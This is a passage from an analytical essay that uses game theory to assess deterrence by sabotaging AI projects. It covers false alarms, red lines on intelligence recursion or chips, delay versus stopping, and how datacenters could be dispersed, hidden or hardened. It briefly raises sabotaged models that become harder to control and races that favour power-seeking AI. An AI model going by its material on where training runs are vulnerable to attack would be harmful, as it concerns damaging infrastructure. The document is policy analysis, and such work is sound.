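The rival's chance of acting, r, has to leave the builder indifferent in the same way. The builder's race fails with probability 0.56r, and each failure turns a gain of 100 into a loss of 100, so a race is worth 100 − 112r. If the builder holds back, it suffers a damaging attack by mistake with probability 0.1 × r × 0.7, which makes holding back worth −7r. Setting the two equal gives:

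**100 − 112r = −7r, so r ≈ 0.95**

The builder therefore races about 8.6 percent of the time, and the rival acts on about 95 percent of alarms. In one round, a bid for dominance succeeds with probability 0.086 × (1 − 0.95 × 0.56), or about 4 percent. The rival attacks an innocent project with probability 0.914 × 0.1 × 0.95, or about 8.7 percent. More than half of its attacks are mistakes. Over ten independent rounds, the chance of at least one successful bid or mistaken attack is about 74 percent.

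Both players scored zero when there were no false alarms. Now the builder loses an average of 6.7 per round and the rival 8.6. A comparison with better intelligence shows that much of this loss comes from the false alarms themselves.

| Quality of intelligence | Builder races | Bid succeeds | Innocent project attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| d = 0.8, f = 0.1 | 8.6% | 4.0% | 8.7% |
| d = 0.95, f = 0.1 | 7.3% | 3.5% | 7.4% |
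| d = 0.8, f = 0.01 | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.9% |

Catching more real races helps only a little, but cutting false alarms by 90% cuts both kinds of failure by roughly 90%, because the rival can trust its alarms and the builder knows the rival will act on them. Intelligence services that fear missing a race tend to accept weaker evidence, which would be a mistake in this game. If the false-alarm rate f rose above about 0.17, the builder would race every time, because holding back would no longer protect it well enough from attack.

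A rival would do better if it could commit in advance to attacking after every alarm. The builder would then always hold back, and the rival would lose only 3 per round, from attacking innocent projects 10 percent of the time. But because the builder always held back, the rival would be sure that any alarm was false and would have no reason to attack. With imperfect intelligence, complete deterrence therefore requires a state that is willing to attack projects it believes to be harmless.

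Debs and Monteiro found something similar about secret arming, though the errors arise differently. In their model, a warning of military investment is never false, so a state that receives one can act with confidence. Peace prevails if the gain from arming, multiplied by the chance of escaping notice, is no larger than its cost. For example, if arming costs 10 and would bring a gain of 40, peace requires the adversary to detect it at least 75 percent of the time.

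If detection is worse than that, finding no evidence of an investment no longer reassures the adversary, so it sometimes attacks anyway. Suppose, with the same numbers, that a preventive war would destroy 20 in total. If the adversary detects half of all investments, war breaks out two times in three, and a quarter of the wars are mistaken. If it detects 70 percent, war is nearly as frequent, but only about 6 percent of wars are mistaken. Debs and Monteiro prove that, in general, better information makes preventive war rarer and reduces the share of wars that are mistaken.

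Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs raise the risk of conflict. They reply that these problems come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They are right about the cause, since a government with no policy of sabotage might still panic at an ambiguous report, and might do something worse than sabotage. But they are defending MAIM as an improvement on unplanned attacks, and it could be one even if it failed to stop some races and led governments to sabotage a number of innocent projects.

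### Winning inspections by threat

Inspections are the natural way to reduce false alarms, and the proposal relies on the threat of sabotage to obtain them. MIRI objects that this is circular, because a state cannot make a convincing threat about a red line it cannot monitor, and it needs inspections to monitor the red line. The state could avoid this problem by threatening other targets, such as ordinary AI services or things unrelated to AI. MIRI says this appears to be unprecedented and thinks states would have reason to resist such blackmail. Even if they gave in, the threatening state would have to examine closely whatever they chose to reveal.

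The objection is not decisive, because a threat can have an effect without good intelligence. In the false-alarm game, poor intelligence gives an innocent builder a reason to want inspections, since the builder suffers when the rival makes mistakes. If inspections cut f from 0.1 to 0.01, the builder's average loss falls from 6.7 to 0.6 and the rival's from 8.6 to 0.9. The builder should therefore accept inspections as long as its loss from exposed secrets is less than about 6 per round. This can break the circle, but only if exposed secrets do little enough harm and the rival is already willing to act on poor evidence.

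Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where civilian and military uses are so alike and so closely connected that inspectors cannot check one without learning about the other. Nuclear inspectors could visit a power plant without finding out much about a country's conventional forces. Inspectors of an advanced AI model would probably need to see its algorithms, training data and how its owners used it, which could reveal military weaknesses and trade secrets. Vaynman and Volpe conclude that the damage to security from such openness will outweigh the benefits of restraint.

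They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies instead. Members would agree to make military AI recognizable, for example with digital watermarks, separate hardware or isolated networks, and would deny valuable technology and markets to outsiders that didn't do the same. Companies might join to win government contracts and keep access to those markets. This could help with AI in weapons, but it would do little for MAIM, whose red line separates research directed by people from research conducted by machines. A recursion could begin in a commercial laboratory whose systems had no military watermark, without breaking the cartel's rules.

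The dead zone also hinders some kinds of inspection less than others. Counting the chips in a building reveals much less than reading the code that runs on them. But it is also weaker evidence of whether a recursion has begun, so the inspections that states would accept most readily are the least useful for enforcing that red line.

### Slow recursions and vague lines

The strength of these objections depends heavily on how long a recursion would take. MIRI points out that some people think it could happen too fast for anyone to identify and stop. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections agree with their own estimate of months or years. They add that if this estimate is wrong, the inspections and other monitoring that MAIM encourages could support earlier red lines with wider margins of safety.

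A slow recursion would be easier to catch, but it would also give governments more time to misread each other. Sarah Kreps, in her chapter of the RAND collection, argues that the main danger is a long period of technological ambiguity before very advanced AI arrives, and that faster and more open progress could be safer. In the false-alarm game, more time brings better evidence but also more rounds, each with a chance of error. The extra time makes the standoff safer only if the evidence improves enough to outweigh those additional chances.

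Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a red line need not be precise. They cite the American threats against unspecified cyberattacks, as well as law, which uses deliberately loose words such as "reasonable" and still influences how people behave. They consider tax law, which avoids such words, unusually fragile. States could begin with an ambiguous line and clarify it in continuing talks by telling each other how they would respond to particular developments.

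A threat can deter even if nobody knows exactly where the threshold lies, which answers part of MIRI's third test. A cautious government may stay further from a vague threshold than from a clear one. Talks could also reduce salami slicing by settling in advance which steps would cross the threshold.

It does much less for the second test. Nobody could overlook an attack that shut down the American power grid, however unsure they were about the response, but a recursion might take place inside a datacenter that looked the same from outside as it had the week before. A court applying the word "reasonable" can hear evidence and call witnesses before it decides, while a state under MAIM would have to judge its rival's conduct largely from what its spies could find. Deterrence can work with an ambiguous threshold, but it is much weaker if the rival cannot tell whether anyone has crossed that threshold.

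### Recursion as a red line in 2026

Reports from two leading American companies make it possible to check how a ban on recursion would have worked in practice. AI systems did much of the work at both companies in 2026, but people still directed it.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 6, 2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". By this it meant a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August, its research organization used 3.1 eight-hour days of AI agents' work for every day of human work. People still set research priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Someone had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to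 eight hours. OpenAI was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Anthropic's position was similar. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company's August risk report attributed a large majority of the code merged into its production systems to its model Claude. This made research significantly faster, but Anthropic did not yet believe it was twice as fast. The company also compared Claude with human researchers at choosing the next step at difficult points in real research. Claude scored 51 percent in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes one of Anthropic's scenarios for the future as full recursive self-improvement, in which only computing power limits the pace of progress.

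Neither company had therefore crossed the red line as Hendrycks and his co-authors define it, because their definition requires fully autonomous research. The definition is clear enough to settle this question, which is a strength, but it would allow a great deal. OpenAI describes its 2028 goal as a researcher that works under human supervision. A company could let AI systems design, run and analyze nearly every experiment, keep a few people to approve the results, and plausibly deny that it had begun a recursion. It might gain most of the speed without crossing the line, in which case the line would fail MIRI's first test.

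The figures also show how easily an outsider could choose the wrong measure. A rival that tracked the share of code written by AI would have concluded in 2026 that Anthropic's research was almost fully automated, although the company estimated that its research speed had less than doubled. A rival that measured the electricity use of OpenAI's training hardware would probably have missed a large change in August. That month, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the computing power assigned to experiments with models of that class fell by 59 percent in a week. Other models took up about 85 percent of the freed computing power, so the total for this kind of training hardly changed.

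The best evidence comes from inside the companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks cannot reveal how much AI is speeding up AI development. Publication helps, and OpenAI wants the law to require companies to track their progress in public, but published figures arrive late. Before June, OpenAI's agents ran for fewer total hours than its researchers worked. The agents moved ahead at some point during the summer, and the public learned of it in September. If a treaty had set its red line there, a rival relying on published figures could have found out up to three months late. That delay would be tolerable if the recursion lasted years, but it could use up all the available time if the recursion lasted months. A government that meant to cross the line would also have a strong reason to stop its companies from publishing.

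### Drawing the line at chips

MIRI concludes that states should draw red lines much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in datacenters. States would then use the threat to prevent the development of advanced AI altogether.

Lines like these do much better on the second and third tests, because chip factories and large datacenters are easy to see and governments can write a limit on either as a number. Whether these lines pass the first test depends on how much computing power a dangerous project needs. DeepSeek's success with modest resources suggests that a limit safe in one year could be too loose a few years later, so states would have to keep lowering it.

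An early line would also delay some of the benefits of advanced AI, as MIRI acknowledges. Suppose these benefits are worth 20 to the builder. Holding back is then worth −20 instead of zero, and the builder complies only if q is at least 120/200, or 0.60, compared with 0.50 before. If sabotage works 70 percent of the time, the rival has to detect at least 86 percent of violations. That is hard for a secret change in research methods but may be realistic for a new chip factory.

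An early red line makes the rival's own decision harder, however, because the rival sees the violation clearly but doesn't know what the builder intends. A country that exceeds a limit on datacenters may be preparing a bid for dominance, or it may want better medical research and cheaper software. In the game, the rival finds sabotage worthwhile only if at least 43 percent of violations would otherwise lead to a successful bid. Its threat may therefore be less credible than a threat against a recursion, even though a recursion is much harder to detect from outside the building.

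*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* goes further and suggests that states could dismantle existing datacenters and chip factories so that a breakout would take longer, much as the naval powers scrapped warships under the Washington treaty of 1922. States could also allow each other more monitoring, as under the Treaty on Open Skies, which let countries fly reconnaissance aircraft over one another's territory. With enough of both, MAIM would become something close to an international agreement to halt dangerous AI development. Hendrycks and Khoja might accept that outcome, since they hope deterrence will lead to verified limits.

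This approach would work best before AI systems can automate AI research. Once they can, a country might break out quickly even with limited computing power, because the systems would help it use that power more efficiently. States might then have to delete their most capable models and return to weaker ones, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* acknowledges that this would be difficult to verify. Inspectors can count the machines in a datacenter, but they could easily miss a hidden copy of a model because it takes up very little space.

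## Does sabotage stop a project or only delay it?

Even a rival that has correctly identified a race and knows where the project is may fail to stop it. In the sabotage game, its attack had a 70 percent chance of stopping the project permanently. Critics doubt that an attack would end a real AI project. Some also doubt that the builder would have much reason to hold back even if it would.

### A threat to take what the builder would give up

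In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary published in the same month as the proposal, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argued that even a credible threat might not deter a state from developing AI. They wrote that halting development has "essentially the same costs as being the victim of a MAIM attack". A state loses its program if it halts or if an attack destroys it, but if it continues, it might keep the program.

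In the game, this means C, the builder's loss from a failed race, is close to zero. The threshold G/(G + C) is then close to 1, so only near-certain detection and sabotage would deter the builder. If q is 0.56 and C is zero, a race is worth 44 on average. Making victory less valuable would not help, because when C is zero the threshold is 1 for any prize.

The strength of the objection depends on what the builder gives up by complying. Rehman and his co-authors compare sabotage with halting all AI development, but Hendrycks and his co-authors ask only that states refrain from bids for dominance, such as an intelligence recursion. A country that complied could keep its datacenters, commercial models and customers. An attack on the forbidden project might also destroy some of these, and that damage counts toward C.

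With q at 0.56, however, C has to exceed about 79, nearly four fifths of the value of winning. Few governments would value their ordinary AI services that highly compared with dominance over every rival. Covert sabotage, the kind of attack least likely to start a war, also does the least damage beyond its target. If states drew the red line at chips and datacenters instead, as MIRI suggests, they would have to give up much of their ordinary AI industry to comply, and the RAND objection would apply almost in full.

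A threat of sabotage is more likely to stop a state from starting a project than to make it abandon one that is nearly finished. Suppose the prize is worth 120 and the whole project costs 20, so G is 100 and C is 20. Before the builder starts, the threshold is 100/120, or 0.83. Once it has spent 15, it cannot recover that money, so only the last 5 is still at risk and the threshold rises to 115/120, or 0.96. A recursion is likely to come late in a project, after the state has spent most of the money.

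All of this assumes that governments judge a gamble by its average result. MIRI notes that states, like people, often dislike risk. A high chance of losing an enormous investment or provoking escalation might deter a cautious government even if the average result favored racing. But MIRI also gives reasons to expect governments to be unusually bold, including fear of a rival's success and pressure at home. A government might also let its companies continue because it feared that any interference would end the country's chance of winning.

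### What an attack destroys

MIRI expects each of the proposal's general categories of attack to slow a project without ending it. One category is interference with a model's training. Developers measure a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice a problem long before the end. They also save copies of the model along the way, and after an attack they can return to the last good copy and lose only the work done since.

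Training runs fail by accident often enough to hide a saboteur, but this does less to prevent developers from repairing the damage, because they can restore an earlier copy of the model without knowing who, if anyone, caused the fault.

Cyberattacks can also destroy equipment. The best-known example is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium. According to MIRI, it probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have. If a project lost 11 percent of its chips and could not replace them, a year of training would take about thirteen and a half months. This comparison is rough because chips in a large training run work in step, so losing some can interrupt the others, but the builder could resume with the remaining chips. MIRI expects that operators would contain such an attack before it reached most of the hardware, and that physical strikes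 would also have trouble destroying enough of it, particularly across several sites.

A defender of the proposal, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, argued that states can cripple any rival project that needs a vast concentration of computing power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, partly agree. They think sabotage or a strike could halt work at a particular datacenter almost at once, but they doubt it could halt AI progress permanently, because progress also comes from better algorithms and chips, which an attack on a datacenter does not undo. These improvements would eventually let developers surpass today's most advanced systems without large datacenters.

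They also judged in 2025 that even well-resourced states struggled to do severe, targeted damage by cyberattack, and that few cyberattacks had made much difference even in wars involving the leading cyber powers. AI could make such attacks easier by finding ways into a project, or harder by repairing the project's weaknesses first.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists historical precedents for sabotage: Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear work, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear program, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. These cases support the claim that states will sabotage programs they fear, but they are weaker evidence that sabotage stops a determined government. North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway, and Iran went on enriching uranium after the Stuxnet cyberattack. Germany was still far from a bomb when it surrendered in 1945, so a delay would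 have been enough in that case.

Saved copies of a model may help less than they seem to if the developer no longer trusts them. A developer who cannot tell when the interference began may have to return to a much older copy than the damage requires, or start again. A government might also hesitate to rely on a model for military research if an enemy could have altered it. A single intrusion could therefore set a project back by far more than the work it destroyed. How much more depends on how well developers can test a model for hidden changes. Sabotage is also risky for the saboteur, because a developer in a hurry might use the altered model anyway. If the alteration had made the model harder to control, the saboteur could suffer as well.

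### A project at half speed

Suppose a project needs 24 months of work, and every six months the rival's attack destroys three months' worth. The project then makes a net three months of progress every six months. It finishes after 42 months, because six attacks destroy 18 months of work. The table shows how the finishing time changes with the damage from each attack.

| Work lost in each attack | Time to finish |
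|---|---|
| None | 24 months |
| 3 months | 42 months |
| 4 months | 5 years |
| 5 months | 9.5 years |
| 6 months | Never |

The project stops only if each attack destroys everything the builder has done since the last one. Attacks that destroy less only delay it, though a delay of several years might serve the rival almost as well.

Two assumptions in the calculation favor the saboteur. One is that the sixth attack works as well as the first, although the builder will have learned from the previous five. The other is that lost work takes as long to repeat as it took originally. Researchers who already know which methods worked should be able to repeat it faster. If they needed only half as long, the project would finish after 30 months instead of 42.

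Sabotage on this schedule has much less effect on a short project. A project that needs eight months of work is attacked once and finishes after eleven months, and one that needs six months is finished by the time of the first attack. Mazarr argues that a state which reaches superintelligence before it is attacked could then prevent the attack, and so would have a veto over its rival's strategy. This is a serious problem if a recursion takes only a few months. The rival would have to prepare its sabotage in advance and use it almost as soon as it detected the recursion.

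### What the rival does with the time

A delay is enough if the danger passes before the project finishes, because either the rival catches up or the two governments reach an agreement. In the game, s is then the chance that one of these happens during the delay.

Suppose the six attacks that gain 18 months cost the rival 30 in total, the same as a single act of sabotage in the earlier examples. If the danger has a 20 percent chance of passing in each additional year, it has a 28 percent chance of passing within 18 months. The rival would give up 30 to avoid an expected loss of 28, so its threat is not credible. If the chance is 40 percent a year, s is 0.54 and sabotage is worthwhile. But with d at 0.8, q is only 0.43, too low to deter the builder even if a failed race costs it 100. Deterrence would need a chance of about 48 percent a year.

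Whether sabotage helps the rival catch up depends on who sabotages whom. Suppose the rival is also building superintelligence and has 30 months of work left, which puts it six months behind the builder. If only the rival carries out sabotage, it will finish a year before the builder, which gives the builder a strong reason to sabotage the rival too. If both do so on the same schedule, the builder finishes after 42 months and the rival after 54. Sabotage has then slowed the race but widened the builder's lead from six months to a year, giving it longer to use its superintelligence before anyone else has one. Stealing the builder's model would close the gap more directly.

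Hendrycks and Khoja hope the extra time will produce an agreement. Sabotage could help by showing both governments that neither can win quickly. But repeated attacks could also convince the builder that the other side is an enemy and that no agreement with it would last. The figure of 48 percent a year also leaves little room for failed talks.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that researchers could use the time gained by sabotage to develop better ways of controlling AI, while governments and societies prepared for its effects. They also warn that in a long standoff, each country would want AI systems able to prevail over a powerful adversary. This could encourage developers to build systems that seek power, and such systems might be harder to control. They consider it unclear whether the benefits of the delay would outweigh this danger.

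### From denial to punishment

An attack that only delays a project is a weak kind of denial. MIRI concludes that a state that expected to dominate the world would not give up its project just because it might take longer. The rival would probably have to threaten something beyond the project, such as a wider conflict or attacks on targets unrelated to AI. This is deterrence by punishment, which overcomes the RAND objection because a state that holds back avoids the punishment.

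The penalty needed to deter a race depends on how well sabotage works. With C at 10 and q at 0.56, a race is worth 38.4 to the builder. If the rival also penalizes every race it detects, whether or not the sabotage succeeds, the penalty has to be at least 48, since the rival detects only 80 percent of races. If sabotage never stops a project, the penalty has to be at least 125, which is more than the prize.

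Punishment can be nonviolent, as in MIRI's example of economic sanctions. But a state that expected to dominate its rivals might also expect to be able to end their sanctions. War is the most frightening penalty, but it would also harm the state that threatened it.

Suppose that sabotage carries some chance of a war in which each side would lose 1,000. The builder will hold back only if that chance is at least 4.8 percent. The rival expects sabotage to prevent a loss of 70, but it loses 30 (K) by carrying it out, so it will accept at most a 4 percent chance of war. With these numbers, any risk large enough to stop the builder would be too large for the rival to accept. If K were 20, a risk between 4.8 and 5 percent would satisfy both conditions, but no government could control the danger of war that finely. The range would be wider if sabotage were more reliable, or if war would hurt the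 builder much more than the rival.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe another way in which weak sabotage could lead to war. Large AI projects may become very hard to attack covertly or through computer networks, partly because their own AI systems could find and fix most of the flaws an intruder might use. A rival government could then threaten only missile strikes. If it believed, perhaps mistakenly, that a datacenter was training the other side's most advanced system, it would have to consider firing on the building to uphold deterrence, at the risk of nuclear war. The escalation ladder would no longer give both sides time to back down, as intended, because its lower steps would not work.

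### The case for imperfect sabotage

Hendrycks and Khoja quote the RAND objection and do not dispute its arithmetic. They answer that the threat of sabotage could still influence a state determined to build superintelligence whatever the consequences. If rivals tie their threats to especially dangerous methods, above all an intelligence recursion, that state has a reason to choose other methods.

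This reply is stronger than it may appear because it gives the builder another alternative to racing. In the RAND objection, the builder chooses between a race and nothing. If the builder could instead pursue slower research that its rivals would tolerate, a recursion would have to be worth more than that research. With C at zero and q at 0.56, a recursion is worth 44 on average, so the builder would prefer any tolerated alternative worth more than 44. Sabotage that was far too unreliable to end the race could therefore still influence how the builder ran it. This only works if the slower research gives rivals time to keep up, because if it also led to dominance, they would have the same reason to attack it.

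The threat alone could also slow a project by prompting the heavy spending on protection that Hendrycks and Khoja expect. If protection took a third of the project's effort, 24 months of work would take 36 months, compared with 42 under the six attacks. The rival would only have to keep its threat believable. But the protection might also make a later attack less likely to succeed.

In their account, a state that fortified its project, refused inspections and negotiations, and ignored a series of limited attacks would leave little doubt about its plans. Fortification alone would prove much less. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient to deter conflict and avoid disruption. Mueller also co-wrote the original RAND objection. The strategy does not aim at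 winning a race, but a foreign government could easily mistake a country that followed it for one preparing a bid for dominance. Suppose that one country in ten is racing, that every racer fortifies its projects, and that half of the others do too. Seeing fortifications would then raise the chance that a country was racing from 10 percent to only 18 percent. Refusing inspections is better evidence of racing, if the inspections on offer would not expose too many secrets.

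Once a state had revealed its intentions, others could consider "sober next steps", as Hendrycks and Khoja call them. Hendrycks and Khoja, who defend MAIM, don't believe that any state would continue at all costs if it expected this whole response. But the response deters only if those steps threaten more than another delay, so on this point their position is close to MIRI's view that punishment would have to replace denial.

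The strongest evidence offered for long delays is the fragile supply of advanced chips. Blocking that supply would address one of the main weaknesses of sabotage, because a builder that cannot buy new chips cannot quickly replace a destroyed datacenter. An attack that would otherwise delay a project by three months might then delay it by a year or more. But a blockade would not remove chips the project already had, so it would work best long before a recursion began, when the rival would have the least evidence that anyone was racing. The shortage would also hurt companies and countries uninvolved in the project.

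## Can a project be dispersed, hidden or hardened?

A project is easiest to sabotage when it depends on one known datacenter. A builder that expected an attack could spread the work over several sites, hide some of them, or harden them against attack. All three would lower s, the chance that sabotage stops the project, and hiding sites would also lower d, the chance that the rival detects a race.

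### How many sites a project can lose

Suppose a builder divides its project among ten datacenters, and the rival has a 50 percent chance of disabling each one, independently of the others. If any single datacenter could finish the work, the rival would have to disable all ten, and its chance of doing so would be about 0.1 percent (0.5 to the tenth power). If the project needs eight of the ten, the rival only has to disable three, and it has about a 95 percent chance of disabling at least that many. The project would then be safer in one building, where it would have a 50 percent chance of surviving.

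The builder's protection comes from spare capacity, so adding sites does not help if the project always needs the same share of them. With 20 sites, of which it needs 16, the chance of stopping it rises above 99 percent, because the share of attacks that succeed varies less when there are more attacks.

How much spare capacity a builder needs depends partly on its lead over its rival. Suppose the builder would finish in 24 months with ten sites running, and the rival in 30. If progress slows in proportion to the sites lost, eight surviving sites would finish level with the rival, and seven would finish too late. If the rival were four years from finishing, five sites would also finish level. Dispersal therefore works best for a state with a long lead, which is also the state its rivals most want to stop.

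Real datacenters do not fail independently, because they may share software, chips, a power grid or a supplier. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that a common flaw lets the rival disable all ten at once. Otherwise, the rival has a 29 percent chance of disabling each site, so the overall chance per site is still about 50 percent.

| Sites the project needs | Chance of stopping it, independent sites | Chance of stopping it, possible common flaw |
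|---|---|---|
| All 10 | 99.9% | 98% |
| 8 | 95% | 70% |
| 7 | 83% | 52% |
| 6 | 62% | 39% |
| 5 | 38% | 33% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 30% |

The common flaw matters most to a builder that thought itself almost invulnerable. It helps a builder whose project needs seven or eight sites, because the losses come together and the rival more often disables only one or two sites. With d at 0.8 and C at 100, s has to be at least 0.625 to deter a race. It reaches that level if the project needs at least seven sites when the sites are independent, or at least eight when they share the flaw.

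### Where the computing power is

A few American companies own most of the world's AI hardware and keep much of it in very large datacenters. Five American companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing. Epoch AI lists Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, as the largest known site, with the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Each of the next four, all in the United States, has the equivalent of roughly 770,000 to 1 million.

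This concentration helps a saboteur less than it might seem, because no single site is indispensable. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), the largest datacenters of late 2025 each held less than 2 percent of the world's AI computing power. Its estimates imply that one of these datacenters could have repeated the largest training run then known, that of xAI's Grok 4, in about three weeks. If a dangerous system needed only that much computing power, the builder could use any of several sites, as in the bottom row of the table. The top rows would apply if the system needed most of its country's computing power.

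Leading developers already use several sites. Epoch AI's records for 2026 show Anthropic using at least six large datacenters and Google with more than a dozen in operation. A government that took over a project could also requisition hardware from others, since the top laboratories do not use most of the world's AI computing power.

Known Chinese sites are much smaller than the largest American ones. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts Huawei's datacenter in Inner Mongolia at the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, about one eighteenth of Colossus 2. A Chinese project on the American scale would have to combine many such sites even if its planners did not want to disperse it.

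### Training across distant sites

Training a model across several sites is difficult because the chips must repeatedly combine their updates to it. In the usual method, each site processes part of a batch of data, calculates an adjustment to the model, and exchanges results with the others before they all continue. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* reports that Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings in this way, and that Nvidia tested a similar method with two datacenters 1,000 kilometers apart. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the semiconductor analyst Dylan Patel says that Microsoft has signed fiber-optic deals worth more than $10 billion to connect its datacenters.

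Epoch AI also sketched a hypothetical network for a far larger run. It would join 23 sites in the eastern United States with 4,800 kilometers of cable and draw 10 gigawatts, about eight times as much as Colossus 2. Each exchange of results would take less than a quarter of a second, and the distance would add at most five days to a 100-day run. The network would cost about $410 million, adding less than 1 percent to the cost of building the datacenters. Companies might accept the extra complexity because no single location can easily supply that much electricity. A rival therefore could not treat dispersal as evidence of a bid for dominance.

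Such a network would give little protection against sabotage. All the sites have to exchange results before any of them can continue, so a failure at one site would interrupt the run until the operators restarted without it. The plan connects the sites with a ring of cables, so saboteurs could also split the network by cutting the ring in two places.

A newer method could make a project much more resilient. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind method that divides a training run among "islands" of chips, which exchange updates without waiting for one another. The team trained a model with 12 billion parameters across four American regions, using connections not much faster than datacenters already have. In separate tests, the researchers deliberately caused hardware failures. Training continued when whole islands dropped out, and the islands rejoined once they were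 working again. In simulations with very frequent failures, the system spent 88 percent of its time on useful training, compared with 27 percent for the conventional method.

A builder using this method could lose several sites and keep working, only more slowly. But the model tested was small. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest model whose training details Epoch AI knew in 2025, had 2 trillion parameters, more than 160 times as many. The tests also imitated breakdowns, and an intelligent attacker could do more harm than switching an island off by leaving it running and corrupting the updates it sends to the rest. The method does allow different generations of chips to work together, which would make a flaw in one type less damaging.

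A state could disperse a project most thoroughly by using thousands of small computer rooms connected by the ordinary internet. In 2025, the largest models trained this way had used about a thousandth as much computation as frontier models. The computation in these runs was growing about twentyfold a year, compared with fivefold at the frontier, but Epoch AI did not expect them to catch up before 2030. A rough extrapolation also suggests that a run spread over 10,000 locations would need six times as much computation for the same result.

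Work done after the initial training is easier to disperse. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and the developer adjusts it according to how well the attempts score. Different sites can generate the attempts separately, even with slightly outdated copies of the model. The startup Prime Intellect did this with more than 800 machines or clusters for its model INTELLECT-2. Generating the attempts took four times as much computation as adjusting the model.

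An intelligence recursion could probably be partly dispersed for the same reason. Its thousands of AI researchers could run as separate copies in different places, although some of their experiments might still need a large cluster. Destroying the datacenter that trained the original model would achieve little once copies were running elsewhere. The best time to attack a concentrated target may therefore be during the initial training, before a recursion begins.

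### Many laboratories to watch

A country can also be hard to stop because it has many laboratories. In his critique for AI Frontiers, Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories developing frontier models, plus several in allied European countries. Some are decentralized and have many worksites. He doubts that either American or Chinese intelligence services could watch so much at once.

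Several laboratories would also give a country several chances to win. In the sabotage game, a single race fails 56 percent of the time. If three laboratories in one country raced separately, and the rival's success against each were independent, all three would fail only 18 percent of the time. No plausible C would deter a government that could count on those odds. But the laboratories would have to share the country's chips and researchers, so each might be slower than a single national project. Some also share buildings, so one attack could set back more than one developer. Anthropic and SpaceXAI both use Colossus 2, for example, and OpenAI and Microsoft share two of Microsoft's largest sites.

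Arnold notes that the original paper discusses decentralization only briefly, suggesting that AI-assisted verification could help in the "far future", when development needs less computing power or less centralization. He objects that the verification tools do not exist and might arrive only after progress toward superintelligence has passed critical thresholds. The objection is strongest for reinforcement learning and for running copies of a finished model, because developers can already disperse both. It is weaker for the largest initial training runs, which still used big, conspicuous sites in 2026.

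### Hiding a datacenter

Large datacenters are hard to hide because they need a lot of power and cooling. Epoch AI has used satellite images and building permits to estimate the size of 99 of them. Its database included an estimated 46 percent of the world's AI computing power on December 3, 2026, although Epoch AI considers anything from 30 to 79 percent plausible. Most of the rest is probably unlisted rather than secret, since the database is mainly American and still expanding. Intelligence agencies presumably know of more sites than a research institute that relies on public records.

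A builder would only have to hide some of its sites. Suppose again that its project needs eight of ten independent sites, but the rival has found only five. The rival still has to disable three, and its chance of doing so falls from 95 percent to 50 percent. With d at 0.8, q is then 0.40, which is too low to deter the builder even if it would lose 100 in a failed race.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests that governments start tracking the location of every AI chip before anyone has built a secret datacenter. That would be much easier than finding the chips later. The tracking would have to cover chips already in use, because someone could build a secret datacenter from older hardware.

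### Going underground

Hendrycks and his co-authors estimate that burying a datacenter would take three to five times as long as normal construction, which would leave rivals plenty of time to attack the unfinished site.

The delay would be a serious disadvantage in a fast-moving field. The largest surface datacenters go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If a surface site took two years, a buried one would take six to ten. Suppose a bunker were designed to match the largest surface site due to open in two years. It would open at least four years after that site. The record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and if that continued, the bunker would open with less than 4 percent of the record holder's power. The builder could wait to install the newest chips, but could not easily enlarge the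 cavern or its cooling. The trend may well slow, and a government might save time by converting a mine, but as of 2026, burying a whole frontier project looked like a poor way to win a race. A smaller bunker, holding copies of a finished model and enough chips to run them, would be more practical.

The sabotage game also shows how burying a datacenter for purely defensive reasons could provoke an attack. Suppose the rival sees a country excavating a site, and that attacking the finished bunker would do too little damage to be worthwhile. As with a breach of a limit on chips, the rival does better to attack during construction if it thinks there is more than a 43 percent chance that the site will lead to a successful bid for dominance. If the country were building on the surface, the rival could wait to see whether a race began, so it would attack early only if it put that chance above 79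 percent.

This argument assumes that the rival is willing to bomb or otherwise wreck a building site in a nuclear-armed country, possibly years before the site could threaten anyone. If the rival hesitates until the bunker is finished, the long construction period gives it no advantage.

### Why both states would want to harden

Even if two states preferred mutual vulnerability to an open race, each would have a reason to protect its own project. Suppose protection lowers a state's payoff by 20 and makes sabotage too ineffective to be worth trying. A protected state can race safely against an exposed one and win 100. If both are protected, both race with an even chance of winning, so the expected gains and losses from the race cancel out and protection leaves each with an average loss of 20.

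| | Rival stays exposed | Rival hardens |
|---|---|---|
| **Builder stays exposed** | 0 for both | Builder −100, rival 80 |
| **Builder hardens** | Builder 80, rival −100 | −20 for both |

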